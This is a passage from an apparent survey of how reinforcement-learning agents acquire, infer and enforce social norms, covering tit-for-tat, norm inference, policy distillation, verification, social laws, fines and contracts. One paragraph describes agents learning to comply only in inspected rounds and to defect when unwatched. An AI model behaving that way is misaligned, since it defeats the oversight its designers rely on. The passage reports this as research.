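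However, a flexible agent can be exploited, because it ends up following whatever standard its partner insists on. In the B-or-S game, a flexible player 1 gets 2 instead of 4 when its partner insists on S. Two stubborn players also do badly together if player 1 has learned an equilibrium on B and player 2 one on S. Player 1 can then earn at most 2 per round, because no partner can earn more than that against player 2's policy, and player 2 can earn at most 1 for the same reason. An agent that does better than this with strangers is no longer playing a best reply to its training partner, so some partner can take advantage of it.

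These results qualify the claim that norms work among strangers and learned strategies do not. Separately trained LOLA agents did cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents that clashed in the bargaining Coin Game had standards their designers had written as formulas, so a written standard isn't enough if the other side has written a different one. The advantage of a written standard is that two developers can compare their formulas and agree on one before their agents meet, whereas they would have to let the agents play to compare two sets of network weights.

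The difference between agents with shared standards and agents with different ones may be smaller than reported. In the repeated B-or-S game, the researchers discarded runs in which agents trained on the sum had settled on the equal outcome. With those runs included, agents with the same standard would sometimes have clashed too. All the agents also knew each other's rewards, which real negotiators often conceal.

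### Expectations and complaints

Bicchieri's account of social norms explains how a norm can sustain cooperation that conflicts with self-interest. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it, provided they believe both that enough others follow it (empirical expectations) and that enough others expect them to (normative expectations). Some people also need the prospect of sanctions to prefer following the rule. Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist even when hardly anyone follows it, if people have stopped believing that others do.

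Such preferences can turn a dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose a player in the donation game finds breaking the norm against a partner who keeps it as bad as losing 2 units. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Defecting against a defector is still better than cooperating (0 rather than −1), so the Prisoner's Dilemma has become a Stag Hunt. If the player believes the partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p − 1 and defecting is worth p, so cooperating is better when p is above one half.

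A learned strategy includes something like the empirical expectations in this account. A Q-learner corrects its estimates when its partner's behaviour changes. A person with a normative expectation can instead keep believing that her partner ought to have cooperated, tell him so, and treat the defection as his fault rather than as evidence against her expectation.

Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, cites experiments in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet did something differently from an adult, even though the puppet had not taken anything from them. They made remarks such as "No, it does not go like this!" A tit-for-tat player has no response to a move that does not affect its own game. The agents that learned from public punishments could punish such conduct, but they went only by what the group tended to punish.

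A complaint also needs a rule that distinguishes a wrong from a response to it. In the feud between the two tit-for-tat players, every defection after the accident is legitimate under the fairness rule, because each follows a defection by the partner. Neither player has grounds for complaint, and the rule gives them no way to end the feud.

### Changing the rule

People who notice this flaw can amend the rule, for example by adding that a player must not retaliate against a defection that answered the player's own breach. This clause ends the feud for every pair that accepts it. In the round after an accidental defection, the victim defects and the offender cooperates. Both must cooperate in the following round, the offender because the victim was only answering the accident, and the victim because the offender has just cooperated.

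A tit-for-tat learner cannot adopt this amendment by changing its estimates. The victim after the accident and the offender one round later are in the same state, CD, since each has just cooperated while the partner defected. The amended rule allows the victim to defect but forbids the offender from doing so. The agent's table has only one entry for that state, so it would need a longer memory and new training to treat the two cases differently.

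Even when an agent has enough memory, retraining takes time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent needs 22 updates to remove nine-tenths of the error in an estimate. If its partner defects by accident once in 200 rounds, the agent needs about 4,400 rounds to make those 22 updates to the estimate for its usual response to an accident.

Editing the policy directly is sometimes much easier. Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift differ only in the move after mutual defection, so an engineer could turn the first into the second by changing that entry from D to C in both players' tables. A neural network has no such entry to change, so how hard it is to amend a learned strategy depends on how the agent stores it.

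Changing the wording of a norm does not guarantee a change in behaviour either. Hindriks and Guala (2014) give two examples in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*. A French law of 1799 forbade women to wear trousers. Nobody had tried to enforce it for a long time, but it was still in place in 2010, when ten ministers proposed its repeal. On many North American highways with a limit of 65 miles per hour, drivers go up to about 75 because they expect the police to ignore small violations. Lowering the limit to 60 would change how they drive only if they came to expect different treatment. *Institutions and their strength* treats such a gap between the rule and regular behaviour as the mark of a weak institution.

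### Is a stable pattern already a norm?

These examples support an old objection to defining norms by their wording. If the wording makes no difference beyond the behaviour that people have an incentive to keep up, perhaps the norm is just that behaviour. Two tables of numbers that sustain cooperation would then count as a norm.

David Lewis started this line of thought with his book *Convention* (1969), which defines a convention as a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem with several workable solutions. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would work as well. Eating and sleeping are regular but not conventional, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis did not require the group to put the convention into words, but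 he did require its members to have common knowledge of it, which a pair of Q-learners lacks. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the pattern holds, knows that others know, and so on.

Later theorists extended the idea to social norms, which they model as equilibria, patterns in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In the game-theoretic models that Sontuoso reviews, a norm still requires correct empirical and normative expectations as well as best replies. Stastny and colleagues come closer to defining norms by the pattern alone, remarking that any equilibrium of a repeated game corresponds to a norm in their sense. The economist Ken Binmore goes furthest, replying to Hindriks and Guala in *Institutions, rules and equilibria* (2015) that the equilibrium theory is fundamental and that Nash's ordinary notion of equilibrium suits it best.

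With a discount factor above one half, two grim trigger players are in a Nash equilibrium, as are two tit-for-tat players and two win-stay lose-shift players. (Geng and colleagues' stability test excludes tit-for-tat because it also covers states that arise only after mistakes.) All three equilibria produce the same unbroken cooperation, but they differ in what should follow a defection. Knowing that cooperation is an equilibrium therefore doesn't settle whether the victim may retaliate, must retaliate or must forgive.

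Hindriks and Guala accept that an institution has to be an equilibrium, because otherwise it would have no effect, but they also require that the players coordinate using a signal and represent the solution in symbols. Their example is a dispute over land. If both parties use the land, they fight and each gets 0. If only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. If neither uses it, each gets 1. The rule "whoever arrives first uses the land" prevents fights and gives each party an average of 1.5 if each arrives first half the time.

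Male speckled wood butterflies behave in much the same way. They wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. When a second male enters an occupied patch, the two skirmish briefly and the newcomer nearly always leaves. Hindriks and Guala argue that the butterflies have no institution of property because they can respond to only one signal, which male was there first. People can represent the arrangement, think of alternatives and switch to one.

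Reinforcement learners fall between the butterflies and the people. Training can lead them to many different equilibria, and groups trained in the same way may settle on different ones, sometimes on one that none of their members prefers. But once training stops, they are as tied to their equilibrium as the butterflies are. Hindriks and Guala also distinguish rules that an observer formulates to summarise behaviour from rules that an agent formulates to guide its own. "Answer every defection with a defection" is only an observer's rule when it describes a table that encodes tit-for-tat, but it is also an agent's rule for a person who has resolved to follow it.

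Symbols also let a group name a status and attach consequences to it. Hindriks and Guala split the land rule into two parts: whoever occupies the land first owns it, and whoever owns it may use it. Stern judging can be split in the same way. One part sets the conditions for a bad standing, and the other permits people to refuse help to anyone who has one. The agents that learned to discriminate by reputation learned only to act on the standing.

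### If people follow norms out of habit

The strongest objection to this comparison is that it overstates how much people reflect, since much human norm-following is as unreflective as acting on a table of numbers. Bicchieri stresses that people often comply automatically. A situation reminds them of earlier ones, and they do what is normal in such situations without weighing the consequences. She treats the beliefs and preferences in her definition as dispositions that a person may never have thought about. For example, someone who routinely tells the truth may not realize until asked that he would stop if he discovered that everyone else lies.

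Heyes also questions the definition of norms as rules in the mind. The clearest examples of rules are sentences that people speak or write, such as "Drive on the right". Psychologists who define norms as mental rules either assume that the mind contains sentences, which is the kind of thing they set out to discover, or leave unclear what a mental rule is. Some norms, such as how much eye contact to make with a superior, are also hard to put into words. She proposes defining normativity by what people do: comply, enforce and comment. In her theory, both implicit and explicit processes produce this behaviour. The implicit processes are genetically inherited and have many other functions in many species. The explicit ones develop in childhood, when children use reasoning and their understanding of other minds in dealings with the people around them.

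If Heyes is right, trained agents may share the implicit half of human norm-following but lack the explicit half. She distinguishes between complying with a norm, enforcing it and commenting on it. Tit-for-tat players comply with the fairness rule and retaliate on their own behalf. The agents that learned from public punishments also enforced a standard on others. None of these agents comments on anyone's conduct, and commenting is how people state a norm, dispute its meaning and propose another.

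The reply weakens two of the contrasts drawn above. Off-path situations are unsettled for people too, as the truth-teller shows. People's habits can also be as local as a training partner's strategy. For example, a visitor who greets everyone with a kiss may cause embarrassment where people bow.

The other three differences still hold, because they concern what people can do when habit fails. Bicchieri observes that surprise makes people aware of the expectations behind their habits. A driver who keeps to the right without thinking still recognises a car on the wrong side as a violation, can blame its driver and can follow a new law that moves traffic to the left. The agents in these experiments can do none of this unless training has given them a separate means of judging conduct. However, only explicit norms can be changed by decision. No authority can repeal the custom about eye contact,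 and in that respect an unwritten human norm is closer to a learned strategy than to a law.

Reinforcement learning might still be able to produce the missing abilities. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2022) describes the mental representation of a norm by three properties that come in degrees: how many individuals it covers, how far a person follows it for its own sake, and how little deviation the person tolerates in others. Gonzalez-Cabrera suggests that a learner could acquire such representations by policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy step by step to increase reward. A tit-for-tat player would score low on all three properties, since it applies its strategy to one partner, follows it for its own reward, and ignores what strangers do to each other. The agents that avoided a forbidden berry even when alone seem to score higher on the second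 property, although they may not have learned that the danger depended on others being present.

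## Can a norm be read out of behaviour?

A newcomer can often work out a group's rules by watching its members. If hungry people keep walking past ripe apples in a neighbour's garden, there is probably a rule against taking them. The inference works because the walkers give up food they want, which self-interest alone doesn't explain. An observer learns less from an unbroken run of cooperation, because several strategies produce it and it is consistent with several incompatible rules.

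### Rules as explanations of self-denial

Oldenburg and Tan turn this inference into an algorithm. Their learning agent starts with a list of 68 candidate norms, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, which combine conditions such as the dirtiness of the river, the number of apples nearby and an agent's role. The learner assumes that the other agents all know the norms and mostly obey them while otherwise pursuing their own rewards. For each candidate, it works out how likely another agent's action would be if that norm were in force and how likely it would be otherwise. Then it applies Bayes' rule:

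new odds = old odds × P(action if the norm holds) / P(action if it does not)

The odds of a norm are the probability that it holds divided by the probability that it doesn't. Every norm starts at a probability of 0.05, and the learner adopts a norm when its probability reaches 0.95. The learner expects others to choose higher-valued actions more often, but not always the best one, so it takes the probability of an action to be proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's value.

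Suppose an agent stands next to an apple in somebody else's territory, where taking the apple is worth 3 to it and walking on is worth 2. Without a norm, it walks on with probability e²/(e² + e³), or 0.27. A norm against taking such apples lowers the value of taking one by 1, the penalty that Oldenburg and Tan used. Both options are then worth 2, and the agent walks on with probability 0.5. If the learner sees it walk on, the odds of the norm rise by a factor of 0.5/0.27 = 1.86, from 0.053 to 0.098, and its probability rises from 0.05 to 0.089. Ten such observations bring the probability to 0.96, enough for the learner to adopt the norm. Seeing a theft multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.73 = 0.68, which cancels less than one observation of an agent walking on.

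In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps, with 13 runs for each condition. Recall is the share of the norms in force that the newcomer adopted, and precision is the share of its adopted norms that were in force.

| Norms in force | Recall after 75 steps | Precision after 75 steps | Recall after 300 steps | Precision after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
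| 3 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

With five norms in force, the newcomer ended up with about 13, four real and nine imaginary. Watching for longer helped it find more real norms, but it added imaginary ones even faster.

Oldenburg and Tan trace the errors to several causes. One norm obliged the farmer to pay a cleaner in apples, but the farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand them over. The newcomer often took this difficulty as evidence that no payment was due, and its confidence in the obligation averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps. It also mistook avoided states for forbidden ones. Because the cleaner kept the river from becoming more than 55 per cent dirty most of the time, the newcomer concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was above that level.

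Other imaginary norms overlapped with real ones. When an agent leaves an apple in foreign territory, its behaviour is evidence for the rule against taking apples there, but it is equally evidence for a rule against entering foreign territory and a rule against taking any apples. If one of these rules accounted for the evidence, a careful reasoner would become less confident in the other two. The learner updates each rule separately, so it becomes more confident in all three. Separate updating is hard to avoid because 68 candidate rules can form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets of norms.

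The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan say that learning norms from sanctions takes millions of steps, but they took that figure from other studies and did not run the two methods side by side. Their learner also had advantages that the learners in those studies lacked. It could see everything the others did, and it started with a list of possible norms that included the right ones. It also started with a reasonably accurate model of the world, whereas a reinforcement learner has to learn even how to collect an apple.

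The same method can create norms that no agent started with. Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together. Each repeatedly drew norms at random, according to its current beliefs, and followed them for 15 steps. When the other two saw it deny itself something, they became more confident that a norm was the reason. The groups converged on shared norms, but many were useless. In eight of 13 runs the agents came to believe that nobody may move while the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, and in six that nobody may move while facing east. (The printed table gives 0.61 and 0.46 per cent, which must be a slip for 61 and 46.) One useful norm, which made egalitarians clean the river, also emerged in eight runs.

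Norms that rarely show in behaviour can die out. When Oldenburg and Tan replaced old agents with inexperienced ones, a prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived only 50 steps, but the obligations faded even when they lived 600. Only the two agents in each role could demonstrate its duties, and agents that resampled their norms every ten steps often abandoned a duty halfway through.

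### A rule or a preference?

The researchers designed the experienced agents in the main experiment to follow norms and to be completely certain of them. These agents also planned their actions much as the newcomer assumed they did. The experiment shows that a learner can recover rules from agents that have them, but not that anyone can find a rule in a policy trained on reward alone.

The results with no norms in force would come closest to such a test, but the published scores aren't enough to decide the question. Precision was zero, as it would be whether the newcomer had adopted one nonexistent norm or thirty.

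It is also harder to predict how a trained agent would act out of self-interest. The guilty agents in Cleanup cleaned the river because being ahead of the others lowered their reward. An observer who assumed they cared only about apples would see the cleaning as self-denial and infer a duty to clean. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), a forerunner of Oldenburg and Tan's work, treats norms and desires as competing causes of an action and infers them together.

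Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study when an observer can separate what an agent wants for itself from its concern for others. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. In their model, agent i maximises

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ rₖ

where rᵢ is its own reward, n is the size of the group and the sum runs over the other members' rewards. The altruism level λᵢ is 0 for a selfish agent, positive for one that wants the others to do well and negative for one that wants to harm them.

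A cook who keeps passing onions to a colleague may enjoy passing onions, or may care about a colleague who enjoys cooking. Pairing the cook with someone who doesn't enjoy cooking helps an observer tell which explanation is right. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can determine every agent's altruism exactly if each agent appears in two groups whose members affect its situation in sufficiently different ways.

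They tested this in randomly generated games with three players. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, their main method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 from several groups and 0.352 from the same amount of data on a single group. A second method depended less on having several groups, with errors of 0.040 and 0.059, but it was less reliable with four players. In a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two to a shift, the main method estimated the chefs' own rewards with an error of 0.016 from data on all three pairings and 0.225 from data on only one.

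Changing an agent's partners can thus test an explanation of its behaviour, but this model does not include norms. In the model, a chef who passes onions because the kitchen rules require it would appear to like either passing onions or the colleague. The demonstrations also came from calculated equilibria, so it is unclear how well the method would work on agents that learned by trial and error.

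### Inferring a norm in a social dilemma

Biancacci's master's thesis, *Norm Inference in Social Dilemmas*, applies inverse reinforcement learning to a game in which two agents gather apples from a shared stock. The apples regrow much as in Harvest, so a map stripped of apples stays bare. Agents that could roam the whole map often stripped it. When each agent had to stay in its own half, they learned to leave enough apples for the stock to regrow.

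Biancacci inferred a reward function from the confined agents' behaviour and trained a new agent on it. The new agent could go anywhere, but it stopped taking apples from the wrong half. Retraining an agent that had already learned to take apples everywhere worked less well than training one from scratch, because the retrained agent first had to unlearn that habit.

A reward function is a set of numbers, so Biancacci needed a further step to extract the norm. She inferred a second reward function from an agent that ignored the norm, and labelled an action a violation where this function gave it a much higher reward than the first did. She then trained a classifier on these labels. It reached an accuracy of 0.9 on the test set, although she acknowledges that some of the labels were wrong. An agent that moved at random but avoided the actions the classifier flagged committed far fewer violations.

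The norm clearly forbids taking apples from the other half, but the demonstrations do not show whether it also forbids walking there. The confined agents never crossed the dividing wall, so Biancacci counted either answer as correct. A deeper problem is that the simulation kept these agents in their halves, so their recorded behaviour looks the same as that of agents who could cross but believed they must not.

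### Constraints in logic

Inductive logic programming produces rules that people can read. It searches for a short logical formula that covers a set of examples. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, combine it with a deep Q-learner in a traffic simulation, where expert drivers stay on the road and stop at red lights. The method repeats four steps:

1. The Q-learner finds an action that looks best to it but that no expert took in the same situation.
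2. The logic program generalizes from this example to a rule, such as "any move that leads off the road is invalid".
3. The system subtracts a penalty from the learner's reward for breaking the rule.
4. The learner trains again, and its new policy supplies the next example.

Like Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer, the system looks for places where experts passed up something attractive. It learned both traffic rules and could also learn an exception. When the researchers added a pothole that cars could avoid only by leaving the road, it learned a new rule against driving into one. Newer rules carry larger penalties, so the car left the road briefly and then returned.

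Deane and Ray report no error rates, and traffic with expert drivers is not a social dilemma. Their first step can also produce the same mistake as Oldenburg and Tan's learner, since experts may have avoided an action for reasons the Q-learner has not learned. At this point, a person can reject a proposed rule and direct the search towards a better one.

### Policies rewritten as programs

All these methods look for a rule in somebody's conduct. When the agent is a trained network, researchers can instead try to rewrite its whole policy as a program. In distillation, a simple "student" model learns to imitate the network, its "teacher". Verma, Murali and colleagues did this in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by training a network to drive a simulated racing car and then searching for a short program that behaved similarly.

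*Imitation Learning of Logical Program Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2022) distils the policies of independent Q-learners in a foraging game into decision trees. Agents and fruits have levels, and an agent can pick up a fruit alone only if its level is at least the fruit's. Otherwise, several agents have to pick it up together and share the reward. The researchers fitted the trees to 50 demonstrations by trained networks on a 5 × 5 grid, using simple tests such as whether there is fruit to the east.

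On the training grid, the programs earned an average reward of 0.82 and the networks 0.98. On an 8 × 8 grid, the programs earned 0.71 and the networks 0.27. On an 18 × 18 grid, the programs earned 0.56 and the networks 0.03. The networks were at a disadvantage on the larger grids because they could see only a 5 × 5 area.

These figures favour the programs as robust foragers but count against them as descriptions of the networks, because a program that succeeds where the network it learned from fails is not doing what that network does. Eberhardinger and colleagues measured reward, not how often the program and network chose the same move. Some of the programs' competence also came from the researchers, who supplied the tests for the direction of fruit and used only moves away from fruit as examples of what not to do.

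The programs are also harder to read than a norm. Each combines the votes of 25 formulas, and the published excerpt lists conditions for picking up fruit, three of which make no difference. A formula sorts actions into two classes, as a norm does, but the second class contains actions the network tends not to take, and nothing marks them as wrong.

Eberhardinger and colleagues state that distillation always loses some performance. But in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues found that compact tree programs matched their neural teachers on a range of tasks, and edited some of these programs to correct their faults in Atari games. The programming language also limits what a program can express. *DiPRL* (2026), which learns programs directly, may settle on a readable but worse program if the best strategy needs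 loops or references to time. A language without references to time could not express the river norm's 20-step deadline.

Other work starts with programs, so there is no network to translate. *KnowPC* (2024) learns readable programs for cooperating with unfamiliar partners. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) considers agents that can read one another's source code. One of its examples, FairBot, cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

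Abdul Kadir, Selamat and Krejcar (2024), in *Norm Augmented Reinforcement Learning Agents With Synthesized Normative Rules*, come closest to extracting norms from agents trained on reward. They derived rules from the agents and used them to adjust the agents' value estimates. The rules improved performance only when the researchers extracted them offline and edited them before use. Even then, a rule can help an agent without describing what the agent was doing before.

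### Checking an extracted rule

A rule that fits past behaviour must also predict new behaviour, especially in situations the agent doesn't normally reach. If an agent remembers only one round of the donation game, an experimenter can easily check the rule completely by putting the agent in each of the four possible states and recording its move, repeating each test if the agent sometimes moves at random. If the agent remembers ten rounds, there are over a million states to test. For an agent with seven possible actions, there are about 80 quadrillion possible sequences of actions over the 20 steps of the river norm's deadline.

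Experimenters therefore have to test a sample of situations. If an agent complies in 300 independent tests, they can be 95 per cent confident that it breaks the rule less than about 1 per cent of the time, but only in the kinds of situation they sampled. Biancacci could have learned more about her confined agents by placing one on the wrong side of the wall, but its moves would still not have shown whether it regarded being there as forbidden.

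Köster and colleagues ran an off-path test by leaving trained agents alone with a forbidden berry. The agents approached it slowly, which fits the rule "never eat these berries" better than "never eat these berries when somebody could punish you".

A single forced deviation can mislead an experimenter about whether a strategy protects cooperation. Under the reputation rule that Song and colleagues' agents learned, a single defection did not benefit the defector, but defecting in every round would have. The experimenter therefore has to test persistent defection as well.

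Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical check of a model of the agents and their world. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (2021) expresses requirements in a logic of time and probability, for example that the probability of an opponent catching agent 1 is below 0.15. The same logic could express the river norm as a requirement that a cleaner who finds the river too dirty cleans it within 20 steps with a probability of at least 0.95. A program called a model checker determines whether the model meets the requirement.

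The agents that matter most for cooperation are the hardest to verify. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) identifies policies with memory and groups of learning agents as the two settings that most clearly show the limits of current methods. Reciprocity involves both, because an agent has to remember what its partner did. Distilling a network into a decision tree makes verification easier, but a proof about the tree applies to the network only where both choose the same action.

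*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends verification to teams of agents with memory, which its authors believe nobody had done before. The method estimates, for each agent separately, what proportion of its possible histories leads to undesired behaviour, and rates the team by its worst member. The agents share a goal, so they face no social dilemma.

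Checking agents one by one would work for a norm such as "cleaners must clean the river", which assigns the duty to individuals. It would not work for "somebody must clean the river", because the group can break that norm without any agent failing in a duty of its own.

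## Can learners be made to follow norms stated in advance?

A designer who writes a norm in advance knows what counts as a violation, whereas an observer who infers a norm from behaviour can only guess what the agents would count as one. The designer still has to get the agents to comply, and the simplest way is to make violations impossible.

### Laws that nobody can break

In 1992 Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed governing artificial agents with social laws, which remove certain actions from every agent's options. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, calculate how much such a law guarantees each agent when actions can fail.

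Their example is a two-by-two grid. A blue agent starts in the north-west corner and earns 1 for reaching the south-east corner, while a red agent starts in the south-east and has to reach the north-west. Each has two shortest routes, one through the north-east corner and one through the south-west. If both go through the same corner, they collide and earn nothing. Under a law that allows only clockwise moves, blue goes through the north-east and red through the south-west, so both arrive.

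Fernandez and colleagues call an environment α-robust if every agent gets at least a share α of what it would earn alone, provided that each follows a plan that would be optimal if the others kept to some default behaviour, such as standing still. They find the highest such α in three steps:

1. For each agent, solve the single-agent problem in which all the others follow their defaults. This gives the agent's best possible return, E, and a list of its optimal actions in every state.
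2. For each agent, find the lowest return, F, that it could receive if all agents chose only from their lists of optimal actions.
3. Take the smallest value of F/E among the agents.

In the grid, each agent would earn 1 if it were alone. Without the law, it could earn 0 because both routes are optimal and the other agent might choose the same corner, so no positive α holds. With the law, α is 1.

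A high α lets each agent plan as if it were alone, which is much easier than considering every combination of actions. Checking the law is harder, because the second step has to cover combinations of optimal actions. If ten agents have two optimal actions each, a single state has 1,024 combinations. The check also requires all the optimal actions, whereas reinforcement learning usually finds one good policy.

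A safe law can still do harm. In another experiment, agents could move fast, with a penalty of 1 and a risk of slipping, or slowly, with a penalty of 2 and no risk. When agents had to pass each other in opposite lanes and fast moves often failed, a law against moving fast improved the result each agent could count on. When agents had to swap corners clockwise, the same law helped on small grids but did harm on large ones.

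These agents want to avoid collisions anyway, so they do not face a social dilemma. α alone would not reveal one. In the public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, a player whose partners keep their units does best by keeping its own, and earns 1. It also earns 1 when everybody follows this plan, so α is 1 although nobody cooperates. If a law removes the option of keeping, α is still 1, but each player earns 1.6. Fernandez and colleagues therefore compare laws by α × E.

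The guarantee also holds only if everyone obeys. If red breaks the clockwise rule and goes north, it meets blue in the north-east corner, and blue loses its reward although it did nothing wrong.

### What a fine has to achieve

If agents can break the rule, the designer has to make violations unprofitable. A player in the public goods game gains 0.6 by keeping its unit. If the designer detects a violation with probability d and imposes a fine F, keeping the unit changes the player's average payoff by 0.6 − dF. The fine must therefore exceed 0.6/d, which is 1.2 if the designer detects half of all violations and 60 if the designer detects one in a hundred.

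The fine must be larger if the designer sometimes fines contributors by mistake. If this happens with probability e, the deterrent effect depends on the difference d − e, so the fine must exceed 0.6/(d − e). With d = 0.5 and e = 0.1, it must exceed 1.5.

A fine of 61 imposed on one violation in a hundred deters a person who has read the rule and done this calculation, but an independent learner has to experience the fine. If it breaks the rule 50 times, it has a 61 per cent chance of never being caught, and each unpunished violation reinforces free-riding. If the designer detects half of all violations, the learner has a 3 per cent chance of escaping five times in a row. Frequent small fines are therefore easier to learn from than rare large ones, even when the average fine per violation is the same.

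Deterrence fails altogether if the agent can tell when the designer is watching. It then learns to contribute in inspected rounds and keep its unit in the others, however large the fine. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training through reward tends to select for this behavior, because complying only under observation earns as much reward as always complying. The paper recommends removing the forbidden options where a prohibition is clear, and relying on dispositions and oversight where a rule needs interpretation.

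### Blocking, fining and paying

Designers can put a written norm into force in several ways. The table applies five of them to the public goods game.

| Means | What happens in the public goods game | What an agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action filter | A program deletes "keep" from the options | Only contribute |
| Penalty in the reward | A program deducts a fine when it detects keeping | Keep and risk the fine |
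| Reward machine | A program pays a bonus that depends on past rounds | Keep and lose the bonus |
| Contract | The players agree that whoever keeps must pay the others | Reject the contract, or keep and pay |
| Predicted reward | A network trained on earlier games gives keeping a lower reward | Keep for the lower reward |

An action filter gives the strongest protection if it judges actions correctly, as Biancacci's classifier of violations mostly did. But a filter that examines only the next move can't enforce every norm. For example, a cleaner with two steps left to reach a river three steps away will miss its deadline whatever it does, even though no single move is forbidden. The filter would have had to send it to the river earlier. An agent trained behind a filter may also have learned nothing about the forbidden actions, so it could behave differently once the filter is gone.

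Adding a penalty to the reward lets the agent account for later fines when it chooses an early move, because the learned value of that move includes them. But the agent can still learn to break the norm when doing so earns more than the expected fine. For example, if speeding earns a taxi 8 and the expected fine is 5, the taxi learns to speed.

An ordinary penalty depends on the current state and action, but the river norm has a deadline, so its penalty must also depend on how much time has passed. A reward machine adds the necessary memory. It is a small program with a fixed number of internal states, which change as events occur in the game. For the river norm, it could start a count when pollution passes 30 per cent, reset the count when the cleaner cleans, and impose a penalty if the count reaches 20.

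Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, study machines that only pay bonuses. In their example, a robot carries goods to a destination through either of two corridors, one of which is under maintenance. The designer gains 2 from each delivery and 1 more if the robot uses the open corridor, and may pay at most 1 per step. If the designer pays 1 for every delivery, the robot has no reason to avoid the corridor under maintenance, and the designer may be left with only 2 − 1 = 1 per trip. Paying another 1 in the open corridor gets the robot to use it, but again leaves the designer with 3 − 2 = 1. A machine that records the robot's route can pay 1 on delivery only if the robot came through the open corridor, which leaves the designer with 3 − 1 = 2.

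Finding a suitable machine is computationally hard in general. Najib and Perelli distinguish between improving a game's best equilibrium and improving its worst. Improving the worst is the safer aim for trained agents, since they don't always reach the best equilibrium. Najib and Perelli's results are mathematical and involve no learning agents.

Bonuses can also be expensive. In a single public goods game with four players, each player's bonus must exceed 0.6, so the total must exceed 2.4, which is the group's entire gain from cooperating. A fine that deters everyone never has to be collected, although detecting violations still takes resources.

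### Contracts that agents may refuse

Agents can sometimes agree on the penalties themselves. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a stage before the game in which one agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. The contract specifies transfers of reward that depend on what happens in the game. Once all the agents have accepted, they can still choose any action, but the transfers happen automatically.

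In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. The contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, so if only one defects, both get −1.5. Each player then does better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (−1 instead of −1.5) or defects (−1.5 instead of −2). Both should accept the contract, because without it they would both defect and get −2 each.

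Christoffersen and colleagues prove that this works in every Markov game whose state all agents can see, if a single agent makes the proposal and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts. The group then earns the highest possible total in every equilibrium where each agent plays its best reply from any state onwards. However, the division can be unfair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer can also demand a payment of 1 for signing. The other player then gets −2, no worse than without a contract, while the proposer gets 0 and takes the whole gain. Limiting the transfers would make the outcome fairer but might lower the total, and if several agents can make proposals, the highest total is no longer guaranteed.

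Learning which contracts to accept is difficult because a contract's value depends on how everyone will behave under it. Ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents, so Christoffersen and colleagues split the training in two. They first had the agents play under randomly chosen contracts, then froze this behaviour and trained the agents to propose, accept or reject contracts. In Cleanup and Harvest, the agents' total reward at least matched that of a single controller trained to act for the whole group, except in Harvest with two agents, who had so much room that they hardly competed. The controller itself may have fallen short of the best possible result, because it had to choose among all combinations of the agents' actions.

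The two-stage training also lets agents adapt to some rule changes without further training. An agent's policy takes the current contract as an input, so agents that have practised under many fines or payments can respond to a new amount. A tit-for-tat learner would need retraining to follow an amended rule. This flexibility is limited because the researchers wrote the form of each contract and left only one number open. That number was the payment for removing a piece of waste in Cleanup, and the charge for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby in Harvest.

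*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) points out that contracts become complicated when they have to specify a payment for every joint action in every state. It instead calculates the smallest exchange of rewards that would resolve a dilemma. For example, each player in the public goods game might keep a share s of its earnings and divide the rest equally among the other three. Contributing then costs a player 0.6s and brings it 0.4(1 − s) from the others' higher earnings, so the player gains by contributing if s is below 0.4. Nobody has to detect violations under this arrangement, but each player has to give away more than 60 per cent of its earnings.

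*CoopEval* (2026), a study in which language-model agents draft contracts and vote on them, notes that some things agents value cannot be transferred.

### Stating the goal instead of the rule

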